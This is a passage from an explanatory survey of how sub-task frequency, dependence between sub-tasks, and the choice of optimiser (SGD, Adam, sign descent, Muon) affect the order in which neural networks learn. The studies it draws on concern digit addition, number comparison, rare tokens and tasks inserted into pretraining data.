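Counting whole questions instead of columns reverses the order, making questions that need only plain addition rarer than questions with a cascade. Only about 5% of random five-digit additions involve no carry (0.55⁵), while about 17% contain at least one cascade. A sub-task's frequency therefore depends on what the researcher counts. Columns are the better unit here because the training loss scores each answer digit separately.

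### Predicting the order

The first version of this scheme appeared in a short hackathon paper by Quirke (2023), *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*. Above the units column, a network that ignores carries gets about 50% of the digits right. Using carries from the column to the right adds about 45 percentage points, and handling cascades adds the last 5. Detecting a carry doesn't improve accuracy until the network also uses it. Quirke expected plain addition to come first, but thought a network could in principle discover the sub-tasks in any order.

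Quirke and Barez predicted the learning order from how often each sub-task occurs, how much the loss falls once the network learns it, and which other sub-tasks it depends on. They expected plain addition first, then carrying, then cascades.

The first two considerations are almost the same quantity. A missed carry makes one digit wrong, whether or not the carry has cascaded, so signal strength is about equal across sub-tasks, and the utility of learning each one is roughly its share of the cases. Dependence predicts the same order, so we can't tell from a correct prediction which consideration was responsible.

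### What the loss curves showed

Quirke and Barez trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. The model had three attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Its training data covered fewer than two million of the ten billion possible questions. The model wrote the answer from left to right, so it had to compute each digit before writing the lower ones.

For the tens, hundreds and thousands digits, the researchers plotted the loss on plain cases and carry cases separately. Both curves started equally high and dropped quickly, with plain addition ahead of carrying, then declined slowly. The cascade curve was much noisier. The network had a low loss on short cascades such as 45 + 55 but a high loss on longer ones such as 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two columns that each sum to 9.

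Frequency poorly explains why the network learns carrying later than plain addition. With random digits, about 50% of the cases in the thousands column are plain and 45% use a carry from the next column. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, carrying would take only about a tenth longer to learn. Quirke and Barez instead attribute the delay to carrying's dependence on plain addition, because the network has to add two digits correctly before it can adjust the result for a carry.

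Long cascades are so rare in random data that the researchers added extra ones to speed up training. They report that the final mix was 61% plain addition, 33% carries and 6% cascades. Random five-digit numbers would give about 61%, 36% and 3%, averaged over the five columns, so the added examples seem to have roughly doubled the share of cascades.

Even so, the network never learned long cascades reliably, probably because its algorithm uses too few columns. To calculate a middle digit, the three heads read that digit's own column and the next two to the right, so the calculation has no information about a carry that starts further away. More training would not help unless the network learned a different algorithm. The failure is therefore a matter of capacity as well as frequency, as it was for the narrow networks that had no room for a rare feature. Quirke and Barez suggest that the small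 network gave priority to the more common carries, but they present this as an assumption.

The researchers' table of final losses does not fit this account well, since the loss is lowest for questions with a cascade and highest for plain addition. They say these values are not very informative because the question types differ so much in frequency, and they rely instead on the curves and hand-made test questions.

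### A second layer and more rare cases

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, solved the problem of long cascades by adding a second layer. Their one-layer network got 1.26% of five-digit additions wrong. Two networks with two layers of three heads each made no errors in a million additions.

The one-layer model's error rate is close to what its algorithm implies. In a random five-digit addition, a carry that passes through at least two consecutive columns that each sum to 9 can start in any of the three lowest columns. The probability is 0.45% for each starting column, or 1.35% in total. If the test questions were random, these cascades could account for nearly all the errors.

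The two-layer networks sort each column into one of three types instead of using the original five sub-tasks. A column is a definite carry if its sum is 10 or more, a possible carry if it is exactly 9, and no carry if it is 8 or less. The networks then settle the possible carries by checking the columns to the right. They classify every column of every question, and only settling a possible carry depends on the rare columns that sum to 9. A researcher may therefore assign a frequency to a sub-task that the network does not perform as a separate step.

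To compute one of the middle digits, a trained network works out the simple carry again from the digits themselves, although it has already calculated a more accurate value. It uses the more accurate value only when the two differ. Quirke and colleagues see this as a sign that the network learned the simple carry first and added the correction for cascades later. This is an inference from the finished network, since they did not track when it learned each step.

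An appendix comes closer to an experiment on frequency. While looking for a network with a lower loss, the team increased the share of hard cascades in the training data. This made training faster but did not lower the loss. Neither did adding heads to a single layer or using two layers with only two heads each. The faster training fits the weak form of the frequency explanation, but the paper does not report acquisition times for different shares. It is also inconsistent about the loss, since another appendix attributes a lower loss to the extra rare cases.

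Neither study isolates the effect of frequency. A cascade is rarer than a simple carry, but it is also a composite sub-task that requires information from more columns. The successful networks had a second layer as well as extra cascades in their training data, so the extra cascades may not explain their success. A cleaner test would be to train copies of the same two-layer network on data with different proportions of cascades and record when each copy first handles them correctly.

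### The order of the answer digits

Adding two five-digit numbers produces six answer digits, counting a leading 0 or 1. Every question trains the network on all six, so they are equally frequent. The strong form of the frequency explanation therefore gives no reason for the network to learn one digit before another.

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had already measured the loss on each of these digits separately in a one-layer transformer. The loss on each digit dropped at a different time, and 15-digit additions produced 16 separate drops. The order varied between runs, although the loss on the two leading digits tended to drop first. They found this odd because the units digit never needs a carry and should be the easiest. Since the task was the same each time, the order probably varied because of chance differences such as the starting weights.

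Quirke misread this result when trying to explain it. Nanda and Lieberum number the digits from the left, so their "token 0" is the leading digit, but Quirke took it to be the units digit. Quirke's explanation, that the first digit is learned early because it needs only plain addition, therefore applies to the units digit rather than the leading one.

In Quirke and Barez's own experiment, the network did learn the units digit first, well before the others. But the highest column also did better than the middle ones, and this held with other random seeds and in longer additions. Quirke and Barez suggest that the network has spare attention heads when it calculates the highest digit, though they did not work out the details.

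The final losses show a similar pattern, in that the network did better the further left a digit stood, apart from the units digit. The loss was below 0.001 for the two leading digits, 0.003 for the thousands, 0.008 for the hundreds, 0.046 for the tens and 0.001 for the units. However, final losses don't show when the network learned each digit.

### Four numbers, learned from the top down

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) found a much more consistent order. They trained a six-layer transformer with about 10.6 million weights to add four random numbers between 0 and 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units. People add in the opposite direction because each carry comes from the column to the right.

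Writing the thousands digit first does not seem to be why the network learns it first. When the written answer was reversed, so that 1740 became 0471, the network wrote the units digit first and could have followed the usual method, but it still learned the thousands digit first and took longer overall. Two other arrangements of the answer digits gave the same learning order, as did reversing the digits of the input numbers.

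The top-down order also held with different random seeds, in networks with 20 million and 100 million weights, and in a billion-weight Pythia language model fine-tuned on addition. Showing intermediate steps in the training text changed the speed of learning more than the order. Ordinary training took about 60,000 training steps, compared with about 10,000 when the text grouped the digits by column, and the order stayed the same. When the text also gave the sum of each column, training took 1,000 steps. The network then still learned the thousands digit first, but it learned the other three almost together.

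Some changes to the network did affect the order. With either of two other ways of encoding positions in the text, the network learned the top three digits in the usual order but had not learned the units digit after more than two million steps. A network that could look both forwards and backwards through the text so far started learning the units digit late, but its performance on that digit eventually overtook its performance on the tens.

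In the standard setup, networks reliably learn equally frequent sub-tasks at different times, which is enough to refute the strong form of the frequency explanation. Part of the thousands digit's lead arises because it is easier to guess. The sum of four such numbers lies between 1,000 and 2,999 in about 92% of cases, so always guessing 1 gets the thousands digit right about 46% of the time. Guessing the hundreds, tens or units digit works only 10% of the time. This difference does not explain why networks learn the hundreds digit before the tens, or the tens before the units.

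### The mutual-information account

Zhao and colleagues explain the order by how much a single input digit reveals about an answer digit. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent.

Suppose a network is adding two numbers and uses only one input digit, a 1 in the units place. The other number's units digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the units digit of the answer is too. The mutual information between the input digit and the answer's units digit is therefore zero, and the same is true for the answer's tens and hundreds digits. The leading digit is an exception, because a high first digit in either input number makes a large total more likely. The network can learn this pattern from one input digit at a time.

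Once the network has information about whether a column produced a carry, a single input digit helps it predict that column's answer digit. Suppose one digit is 1, the column produced a carry, and no carry came in from the right. The other digit must be 9, so the answer digit is 0. If the first digit were 9 instead of 1, the other could be anything from 1 to 9, and the answer digit anything from 0 to 8.

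Zhao and colleagues prove two results for the addition of four uniformly random numbers. When the carries are unknown, no single input digit gives any information about any answer digit except the highest. When the carry out of a column is known, each input digit in that column gives information about that column's answer digit. The highest answer digit is the carry out of the hundreds column, so learning it gives the network what it needs to learn the hundreds digit. They propose that the network then learns the remaining digits in the same way, down to the units.

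Until the network has some information about the carries, the lower digits present the same kind of problem as parity on random bits. The argument doesn't depend on frequency, since every digit occurs in every question.

During training, the team measured how strongly the network's predictions depended on individual input digits. For each answer digit, this dependence rose to the level found in the data at about the time the error on that digit dropped, and the total loss fell in steps at the same points. The match is suggestive, but any network that answers correctly must reproduce the statistics of correct answers, however it learned. The researchers also acknowledge that the measurements do not directly identify how the network represents a carry.

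### Blocking one digit to see what happens to the others

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the team replaced one answer digit with a random digit throughout the training data, so that the model could not learn to predict that digit.

| Randomised digit | Order in which the network writes the answer | Effect on the other digits |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | Units first | Network learns none of them |
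| Hundreds | Units first | Tens error stays above 20%, units not learned |
| Tens | Units first | Network learns all of them |
| Units | Units first | Network learns all of them |
| Thousands | Thousands first | Network learns none of them |
| Hundreds | Thousands first | Network learns tens and units about five times later |

The units digit of the sum depends only on the four units digits of the input. Yet a network that could not learn the thousands digit did not learn the units digit either, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. When the network writes the units digit first, the random thousands digit is not yet in its input, so it can interfere with the units digit only through the weights.

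Random answers also produce noisy gradients, which might have slowed all learning. The team therefore kept all the answers correct but removed the thousands digit from the loss, so the network was not trained on it. Error rates on the three lower digits stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing, for 800,000 steps. Removing the hundreds digit from the loss had the same effect on the tens and units.

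This experiment tests the dependence between sub-tasks directly, while holding the frequency of the lower digits constant. As with composite parity, leaving out a related sub-task can make a network fail at one it trains on in every example. The dependence comes from how gradient descent finds the solution, so listing the logical steps of addition would not reveal it.

The results only partly support a chain from higher to lower digits. Randomising the tens did not stop the network from learning the units, and when the network wrote the thousands first, randomising the hundreds only delayed learning of the lower digits, so the network must have other ways to learn them. Learning the higher digits is also not always enough, since some networks did so and never learned the units.

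### Why the studies disagree about the units digit

Quirke and Barez found that networks trained to add two numbers learned the units digit first, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that networks trained to add four learned it last. The units digit does become harder with more numbers, because there are 100 possible combinations of two digits but 10,000 of four. This does not fully explain the disagreement, because Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to add two numbers, and these still learned the highest digit first and the units digit last, whichever end of the answer they wrote first.

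Quirke and Barez also used one layer instead of six, five-digit numbers instead of three-digit ones, and training data with extra cascades. The extra cascades could matter under the mutual-information account, because the proof assumes that all input digits are random and independent. In a cascade, pairs of digits must add up to 9, so one digit determines the other, and many answer digits are 0. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which of them reverses the units digit's place in the learning order. Depth alone is also an unlikely explanation, because Nanda and Lieberum's network had a single layer too and tended to learn the leading digits first.

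### Multiplication from both ends

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The networks learned the units digit of the answer early and worked upwards from it, while also working downwards from the highest digit. The pattern was the same for other arrangements of the answer and for numbers of up to 50 digits.

The units digit of a product is learned early, which fits the mutual-information account. It depends on only two input digits, and either can be informative alone: if one is 0, the answer digit is 0, and if one is 5, the answer digit is 0 or 5. When numbers are added instead, the other random digits hide any such pattern. The team's measurements also showed that dependencies near both ends of the product emerged early.

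The top-down half of the result is less certain. The training numbers had one to 40 digits, so only a few examples used the highest positions. If frequency set the order, the network would learn those positions last. But the team scored each digit position separately and filled the empty positions of short answers with zeros, which a network gets right as soon as its answers are the correct length. If the test numbers varied in length like the training numbers, the highest positions would have low error rates early on even if the network could not yet calculate them. Some of the apparent progress from the top could therefore come from the scoring method.

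### Comparing and sorting numbers

In another task, a network had to decide which of two four-digit numbers was larger, or whether they were equal. The sub-tasks here have very different frequencies, unlike the answer digits in addition. With random numbers, comparing the first digits is usually enough, and pairs that share their leading digits are rare. Zhao and colleagues also built a balanced training set with five groups of equal size, whose numbers shared at least zero, one, two, three or all four leading digits. The shares in the table follow from the two sampling methods.

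| What settles the comparison | Random pairs | Balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | 88.9% | 17.8% |
| Second digit | 10% | 20% |
| Third digit | 1% | 20% |
| Fourth digit | 0.1% | 20% |
| Numbers are equal | 0.01% | 22.2% |

Random sampling would have put only about five pairs of equal numbers in the team's training set of 45,000 pairs. When the team used balanced sampling instead, the network improved on all five groups at about the same time. The frequency explanation predicts this for sub-tasks that are nearly equally common, even though a person would compare the digits one after another.

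Learning these sub-tasks together caused interference. The network soon learned to compare numbers that differed only in the first digit, such as 9157 and 1157. Around step 200, its error on these pairs rose again while it was learning to recognise equal numbers, apparently because the three matching digits counted as evidence that the numbers were equal. The network later learned to handle both cases. The same temporary rise in error appeared with other random seeds.

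In the team's sorting experiments, the network did worse on cases that stayed rare. Trained to sort four random numbers between 0 and 9,999, it soon reached perfect accuracy on similar questions. But its accuracy stalled at around 70% when the numbers differed only in the fourth digit, and stayed below 10% when they had one, two, three and four digits respectively. Only about two of every 100,000 random questions have this mixture of lengths, so a random test set would rarely reveal the failure.

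The team then trained a network on numbers of three or four digits, with both lengths equally likely and more numbers that shared their first digits. The network first learned to produce numbers of the right length, then learned the digit comparisons mostly in parallel, with the fourth digit last. The training data never forced the first three digits to match, so the fourth digit settled fewer comparisons than the others. Its delay therefore fits the frequency explanation, but comparing the fourth digit is also the last step in the logical order.

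When all the training numbers had four digits, the network reached 80% accuracy on the first digit after 130 steps, and when the lengths were mixed, it took 310. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to competition between comparing lengths and comparing digits. Frequency could explain it almost as well. With mixed lengths, half of all pairs differ in length, so the first digit matters only half as often. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, this alone would double the number of steps, close to the measured factor of 2.4.

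## Experiments that change the optimiser

In the addition experiments, changing the share of hard cases often also changed how hard those cases were. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the data fixed and changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. If networks learn frequent sub-tasks first because the summed gradients for those sub-tasks are larger, an optimiser that rescales gradients should make the learning order depend less on frequency.

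### What each optimiser does to a small gradient

Suppose a network has two weights, each one unit away from its target. The first is used for a common sub-task (p = 0.9) and the second for a rare one (p = 0.1). Under squared error, the gradients start at 0.9 and 0.1 and shrink as the weights approach their targets.

Plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηp at every step. With η = 1.11, the common weight reaches its target in one step, while the rare weight needs about six steps to halve its error. Raising η speeds up the rare weight, but above 2.22 the common weight overshoots by more each time and training diverges. The common sub-task therefore limits the learning rate for both. At the learning rate that solves the common sub-task in one step, a sub-task a thousand times rarer would need about 690 steps to halve its error.

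Sign descent ignores the sizes of the gradients, so with steps of 0.01 both weights arrive after 100 steps.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second and moves the weight in proportion to the result. For a steady gradient of 0.1, the result is 0.1/√0.01 = 1, and a steady gradient of 0.9 also gives 1, so a small steady gradient moves a weight as far as a large one. An intermittent gradient moves it less. If the gradient is 1 in one batch out of ten and 0 in the rest, both averages are about 0.1, and the result is about 0.32. Noise from other examples raises the second average without raising the first. If noise dominates the second average, learning speed is again proportional to frequency, as in the Resource model with a large N0.

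Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It splits a running average of the gradient matrices into singular modes, sets the strength of every mode to 1, and uses the sum to update the weights. Spectral gradient descent follows the same rule but uses the current gradient instead of an average.

Muon and sign descent behave alike if each sub-task has its own weights, but not if sub-tasks share them. In a 2 × 2 matrix, for example, suppose the common sub-task pushes all four weights up by 0.45, while the rare one pushes the two diagonal weights up by 0.05 and the other two down by 0.05. The total push is 0.5 on each diagonal weight and 0.4 on each of the others. Since all four totals are positive, sign descent raises every weight equally, which makes progress only on the common sub-task. Muon separates the two patterns and moves equally far along both.

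| Optimiser | Separate weights: common, rare | Shared weights: common, rare |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Sign descent | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Muon | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The figures show progress in the first step, in units of the step size. Once the network has learned the common sub-task, only the rare sub-task contributes to the gradient, and sign descent then learns it as fast as it learned the common one. The right-hand column therefore reproduces the Domino effect.

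### Rare words under gradient descent and Adam

Language models trained with Adam reach a much lower loss than those trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on batches. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues traced much of this difference to rare words in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024). They trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, on Wikipedia text. They sorted the 50,608 distinct tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text, and tracked the loss on each group.

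With SGD, the model made little or no progress on the rare groups. After 15,000 steps, the loss on the rarest tenth of the text was still higher than at the start, probably because the model had first learned to expect common words everywhere. With Adam, all ten groups improved. The pattern was the same on text the model had not trained on.

Slow learning of rare classes matters more in language modelling than in a two-class problem, where a class with 1% of the examples contributes little to the average loss. Text has heavy-tailed class imbalance, which means there are so many rare words that together they make up much of the data. If the frequency of the kth most common token were exactly proportional to 1/k, the 170 or so most common tokens would make up half of the text, and the other 50,000 would make up the rest.

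Rare words may also be harder to predict than common ones, so the team reproduced the effect with images. They took about 50,000 handwritten digits in ten classes and added 51,200 copies, each with a small barcode in one corner. Each combination of digit and barcode formed its own class, giving 10,240 new classes of five images each. About half the data therefore belonged to classes a thousand times rarer than the original ten. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam improved on both halves. When the team trained the same network on the barcoded images alone, both optimisers reached negligible error within 200 steps, so the barcodes themselves were not what held gradient descent back.

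Removing the ten common classes only doubled the share of each rare class, from about 0.005% to 0.01%. Doubling a sub-task's own frequency should not turn near-total failure into success within 200 steps. The two-weight example suggests instead that the common classes had limited the learning rate. If so, how fast gradient descent learns a sub-task depends on its frequency relative to the most common sub-tasks, so its share of the data alone does not predict how long it takes to learn.

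The effect also appeared in a larger image network trained on ImageNet photographs. SGD and Adam performed similarly when every class had ten photographs. When the kth most common class had about 1,300/k photographs, SGD fell behind Adam on the rare classes.

### Random labels and the role of coherence

In the simplest version of the experiment, Kunstner and colleagues trained a linear model on 22,528 lists of random numbers. They assigned labels from 4,095 classes of very unequal size independently of the inputs, so there was no pattern to learn. The model had enough weights to memorise every label, but gradient descent still made less progress on the rare classes than Adam did.

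But the slowdown depended on how similar the inputs were. In a smaller data set, the team drew input values with a mean of 1, so all the inputs pointed in broadly the same direction, and gradient descent was slow on the rare classes. When they drew values with a mean of 0 instead, the inputs were nearly orthogonal and the slowdown disappeared, even though the class frequencies were the same. With orthogonal inputs, the model learns each example separately, as the gradient argument predicts for a group whose members share no direction.

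To find out which part of Adam helps, the researchers trained the last layer of a small transformer with several optimisers. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length sped up training but did less to narrow the gap between common and rare words, since it doesn't change the relative sizes of the updates to different weights. Sign descent performed about as well as Adam. Each update used the full data set, so the gap can arise even when every batch contains rare words.

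They also solved a simplified problem in which each class has a single input of its own. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on a class with frequency p eventually falls in proportion to 1/(pt), so learning time is again proportional to 1/p. Under sign descent with c classes, the loss is

log(1 + (c − 1)e^(−ct))

This formula does not contain p, so all classes improve together. The researchers acknowledge that the problem favours sign descent because every class has separate weights.

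Their explanation for Adam's advantage also involves curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. During training, the weights associated with a rare class tend to have both small gradients and low curvature. Adam takes larger steps relative to the gradient where gradients are small, and low curvature makes those larger steps safe.

Reweighting the loss is a more direct way to enlarge the gradients of rare classes. Multiplying each class's loss by 1/p, where p is the class's frequency, cancels the effect of frequency, and multiplying by 1/√p cancels part of it. On four test problems, weights of 1/√p consistently improved on ordinary SGD. Weights of 1/p did better still on two problems but worse on the other two, possibly because minimising a heavily reweighted loss does not necessarily lower the original one.

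Whether sign descent has an advantage over gradient descent depends on how quickly word frequencies fall off. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyses a model that predicts each word from the previous one, where the kth most common word has frequency proportional to 1/k^α. As the vocabulary grows, sign descent needs fewer steps than gradient descent if α is at most 1, which includes the usual approximation for ordinary text, α = 1. If α is greater than 1, sign descent scales worse with vocabulary size than gradient descent.

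### Muon on rare facts and hidden groups

Facts stored in a language model share weights, so Muon should help with rare facts even where Adam does not. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million weights to answer questions about 32,768 invented people. The most common person had 196,608 training questions, and each of the 16,384 rarest had six. The model soon answered questions about the most common people almost perfectly, whether trained with SGD, Adam or Muon. SGD did poorly on the rare people, Adam did better, and Muon learned them faster than Adam and with less variation between runs.

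The team also applied Muon to only some of the weights and left the rest to Adam. Using Muon on the feed-forward layers and the attention weights that carry content produced large gains on people who appear rarely in the training data. The gains were small when they used it on the attention weights that determine which tokens the model attends to, although the two groups of attention weights are the same size. The researchers argue that the content-carrying matrices store each fact as a separate pattern linking a subject to an answer. A fact's frequency sets the strength of its pattern in the gradient, and Muon makes these strengths equal. They prove for a one-layer model that Muon learns common and rare facts almost equally well however the network encodes them. Sign descent does so only for some encodings, and learns facts unevenly under others in which they overlap.

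Muon also gave a lower average loss than Adam on ordinary web text (3.57 against 3.92), but the average does not show how much of the gain came from rare words. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) suggests that imbalance is only part of the reason. It compares how sharply the loss curves along each optimiser's updates. The difference in this curvature between Adam and Muon grew from 0.63 to 1.13 as the researchers made synthetic data more imbalanced, so more than half of the final difference was already present at the lowest imbalance setting.

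Other comparisons of Muon and Adam have given mixed results. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) trained image networks on ten classes, five of which had 20 times as many examples as the others. After one pass through the data, accuracy on the rare classes was about 20% with Muon and below 10% with sign-based and length-normalised updates. But when they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, Adam did best on the rare classes. Adam also beat Muon on the worst-performing group in a sentence-comparison task. In a separate test, weighting the loss in favour of rare classes evened out learning across classes more than Muon did, though it requires knowing which classes are rare.

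Many sub-tasks don't have a label of their own. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, tested such a case by training a network to decide whether a patch of forest was lodgepole pine or "other". About half the patches were lodgepole pine, but only 1.6% were aspen, one of the tree types labelled "other". Early in training, accuracy on aspen was 51% with SGD, close to guessing, and 64% with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The difference was much smaller on the remaining data (88% and 91%).

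They also made one class of an image data set rare and averaged accuracy over the first 30 iterations.

| Optimiser | Rare class | Other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 86.0% | 92.9% | 6.9 points |
| AdamW | 91.8% | 95.5% | 3.6 points |
| Muon | 96.5% | 98.4% | 1.9 points |

Each change of optimiser narrowed the gap, but the rare class still lagged. In a repeat of the Wikipedia experiment, the loss on the rarest 5% of tokens rose throughout training with SGD, but rose and then fell with AdamW and Muon.

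Lezane and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the length of the initial phase of training, when every step helps the majority no matter which small group is the minority. If ψ is the minority's greatest possible influence on the gradient, which is roughly proportional to its share, the bound grows as 1/ψ² for gradient descent but only as 1/ψ for sign and spectral descent. The bounds therefore suggest that gradient descent should fall further behind as the minority shrinks, with the ratio of its time to that of sign descent growing as 1/ψ. In two regression problems the ratio did grow, as 1/ψ^0.90 in one but much more slowly, as 1/ψ^0.37, in the other.

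### The edge of stability

Even under plain gradient descent, changing the learning rate η can shift progress from some examples to others. In the two-weight example, training diverges above η = 2.22 because the curvature along the common weight is 0.9, and gradient descent is stable only if η times the curvature is below 2. In a deep network, the curvature changes during training, and its value in the steepest-curving direction often rises to about 2/η and stays there. The weights then oscillate along that direction while the loss keeps falling over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

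*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* trained a small network on 10,000 images of cars and trucks and followed four groups of 50 images. Each group made up 0.5% of the data, so the groups did not differ in frequency. When the network reached the edge of stability, the researchers made a copy with half the learning rate, which moved the copy away from the edge. They compared the two networks after equal amounts of training, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate.

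| Group | How the team chose or made it | Where its loss fell faster |
|---|---|---|
| Typical images | Close to the average of their class | Away from the edge |
| Boundary images | Similar to images of both classes | Away from the edge |
| Shifted images | Typical images moved away from the other class | At the edge |
| Mislabelled images | Typical images with the wrong label | At the edge |

The shifted images benefited because their gradients lined up with the direction of highest curvature. When training reached the edge of stability, the squared cosine between the shifted images' average gradient and that direction was close to 1, while for boundary images it was below 0.2.

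All the shifted images had moved in the same direction in pixel space, along the line between the average car and the average truck. To test whether this mattered, the team instead moved each image the same distance in a random direction at right angles to that line. The group's size, labels and distance from its class average stayed the same, but its alignment collapsed, its influence along the direction of highest curvature fell to about a tenth of its earlier value, and most of its advantage disappeared.

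This experiment directly supports the role of coherence, because it changed how well the examples agreed while keeping their frequency constant. It also shows how a group with only 0.5% of the data can have a large effect on training. Being unusual was not enough to produce this effect, since the randomly shifted images were just as far from the average.

Alignment helps only while a group still has sizeable gradients. The main experiments used squared error. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradients of the shifted images shrank as the network became confident about them, and only the mislabelled images still benefited from the edge. The effect also weakened as the number of classes grew. The experiment compares losses instead of acquisition times, and only in small networks trained on the full data set at every step.

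### Flattening and reversal

Whether a different optimiser flattens frequency order or reverses it can depend on the threshold for counting a class as learned. In the linear model that Vasudeva and colleagues solve, each class has one weight, which grows towards a final value of p/(p + 0.125), where p is the class's frequency and 0.125 is the variance of the input noise. Under gradient descent, the weight approaches this value at a rate of p + 0.125. Under spectral gradient descent, all the weights grow at the same constant speed until each reaches its final value. The times below are calculated from their formulas for two of the three classes in their example. They can be compared within a row but not between optimisers.

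| Measure | Common class (p = 0.5) | Rare class (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Final value of the weight | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Gradient descent: time to reach 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Gradient descent: time to reach 90% of final value | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Spectral descent: time to reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spectral descent: time to reach 90% of final value | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Under spectral descent, the common and rare classes reach an absolute threshold at the same time, but the rare class is first to reach a threshold set relative to each class's final value. It is first only because its final value is lower, and its weight is never larger than the common class's.

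The random-label experiment showed a larger reversal. With Adam, the linear model assigned probabilities close to 1 to the correct answers for the rarest classes, and lower probabilities for the common ones. Gradient descent had produced the opposite order on the same data. The rarest classes had two examples each and the most common had 2,048, so the rare ones were probably easier to memorise. Once Adam had weakened the effect of frequency, this difference in difficulty could determine which classes the model learned first.

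Adam weakens frequency order much less in networks whose sub-tasks share neurons. Michaud and colleagues used Adam in their parity experiments, yet rare sub-tasks still took much longer to learn. The gradients of the rarest sub-tasks were noisy as well as small, and Adam's rescaling helps less with such gradients.

Frequency order therefore depends on both the data and the optimiser. The data determine how often a sub-task contributes to the gradient and how well its examples agree, but the same data can produce a long delay under gradient descent and a short one under Adam or Muon. How much these optimisers shorten the delay depends on whether sub-tasks share weights and how noisy the gradients are, so the optimiser doesn't account for a fixed share of it. In the tests on natural text and images, they usually narrowed the gap in learning speed between frequent and rare sub-tasks without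 reversing the order. Some of the remaining gap in test accuracy may be unrelated to learning speed, because a network has less to generalise from when a sub-task has only a handful of examples, whatever the optimiser.

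## Experiments that insert tasks into language-model pretraining at set rates

Kunstner and colleagues could count how often each word occurred in Wikipedia because a word is a fixed string of characters. No search would find every instance of a skill such as comparing two numbers, because price lists, sports reports and election results all exercise it in different wording. Huang and colleagues therefore invented tasks that ordinary text almost certainly does not contain and inserted them at chosen rates into the data for pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. The rest of the data is natural text, so the inserted task competes with everything else the model is learning.

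The number of times an inserted task appears in training can differ from the number intended. The corpus may already contain matching text, so for *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed 7,540 such documents before placing each of their texts in a gap between two ordinary documents. Random insertion also makes the count vary. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), facts with a target of 1,000 insertions received 1,012 on average, with a standard deviation of 32. Facts with a target of 20 received 20.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, about a quarter of the target. Two rare facts with the same target can therefore differ considerably in how often they appear in training.

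### The OLMo experiments

Huang and colleagues used the architecture and training code of OLMo, a family of language models whose data and checkpoints are public. They trained models of five nominal sizes (4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion weights) on up to 210 billion tokens of natural text. The models differed mainly in width, though the smallest had 8 layers and the others had 16.

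Both inserted tasks use 100 ordinary tokens chosen at random, each standing for a number from 0 to 99. Each example is two of these tokens followed by an answer. In the comparison task, the answer is one extra token if the first number is smaller than the second and another if it isn't. One example reads "address analyze pony", where "pony" means true. In the modular-addition task, the answer is the token for the sum of the two numbers, with 100 subtracted if the sum is 100 or more. The model never sees the numbers themselves, so it must infer their order or arithmetic from the examples. Each task has 10,000 possible examples. The team trained on half of them and kept the other half to test whether the model had learned the rule or only memorised answers.

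The examples overwrote the first few tokens of training sequences. The rates ranged from 7.8 in a thousand to 2.4 in a hundred million, or from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. The table converts some of these rates for the comparison task, where a batch held about 4.2 million tokens and a full run had about 50,000 batches.

| Examples per token of text | Examples per batch | Examples in a full run | Average appearances of each training example |
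|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 5,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 500,000 | 100 |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 50,000 | 10 |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 5,000 | 1 |

The models learned the comparison task sooner when it appeared more often. The runs differed only in the insertion rate, so difficulty, variety and signal strength stayed the same. This is strong causal evidence for the weak form of the frequency explanation in a realistic setting.

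The team also compared the inserted task with two natural ones in the same runs. One was to complete "it has increased from [number] to" with a larger number, and the other was to add two numbers below 100. Here too, the models learned the tasks in order of frequency. This comparison is weaker evidence, because searching for exact phrases gives only a lower bound on how often the natural tasks occur, and two natural tasks are too few to show that frequency alone sets the order.

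The two inserted tasks suggest that frequency alone does not explain when a model learns a task. Comparison and modular addition have the same format and the same number of possible examples, but modular addition apparently has to be much more common before a model learns its rule. The team compared model sizes at about ten examples per batch for comparison and about 1,000 per batch, the highest rate, for modular addition. On modular addition, only the larger models, at the higher rates, went from memorising the training sums to solving new ones.

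### Model size and rare tasks

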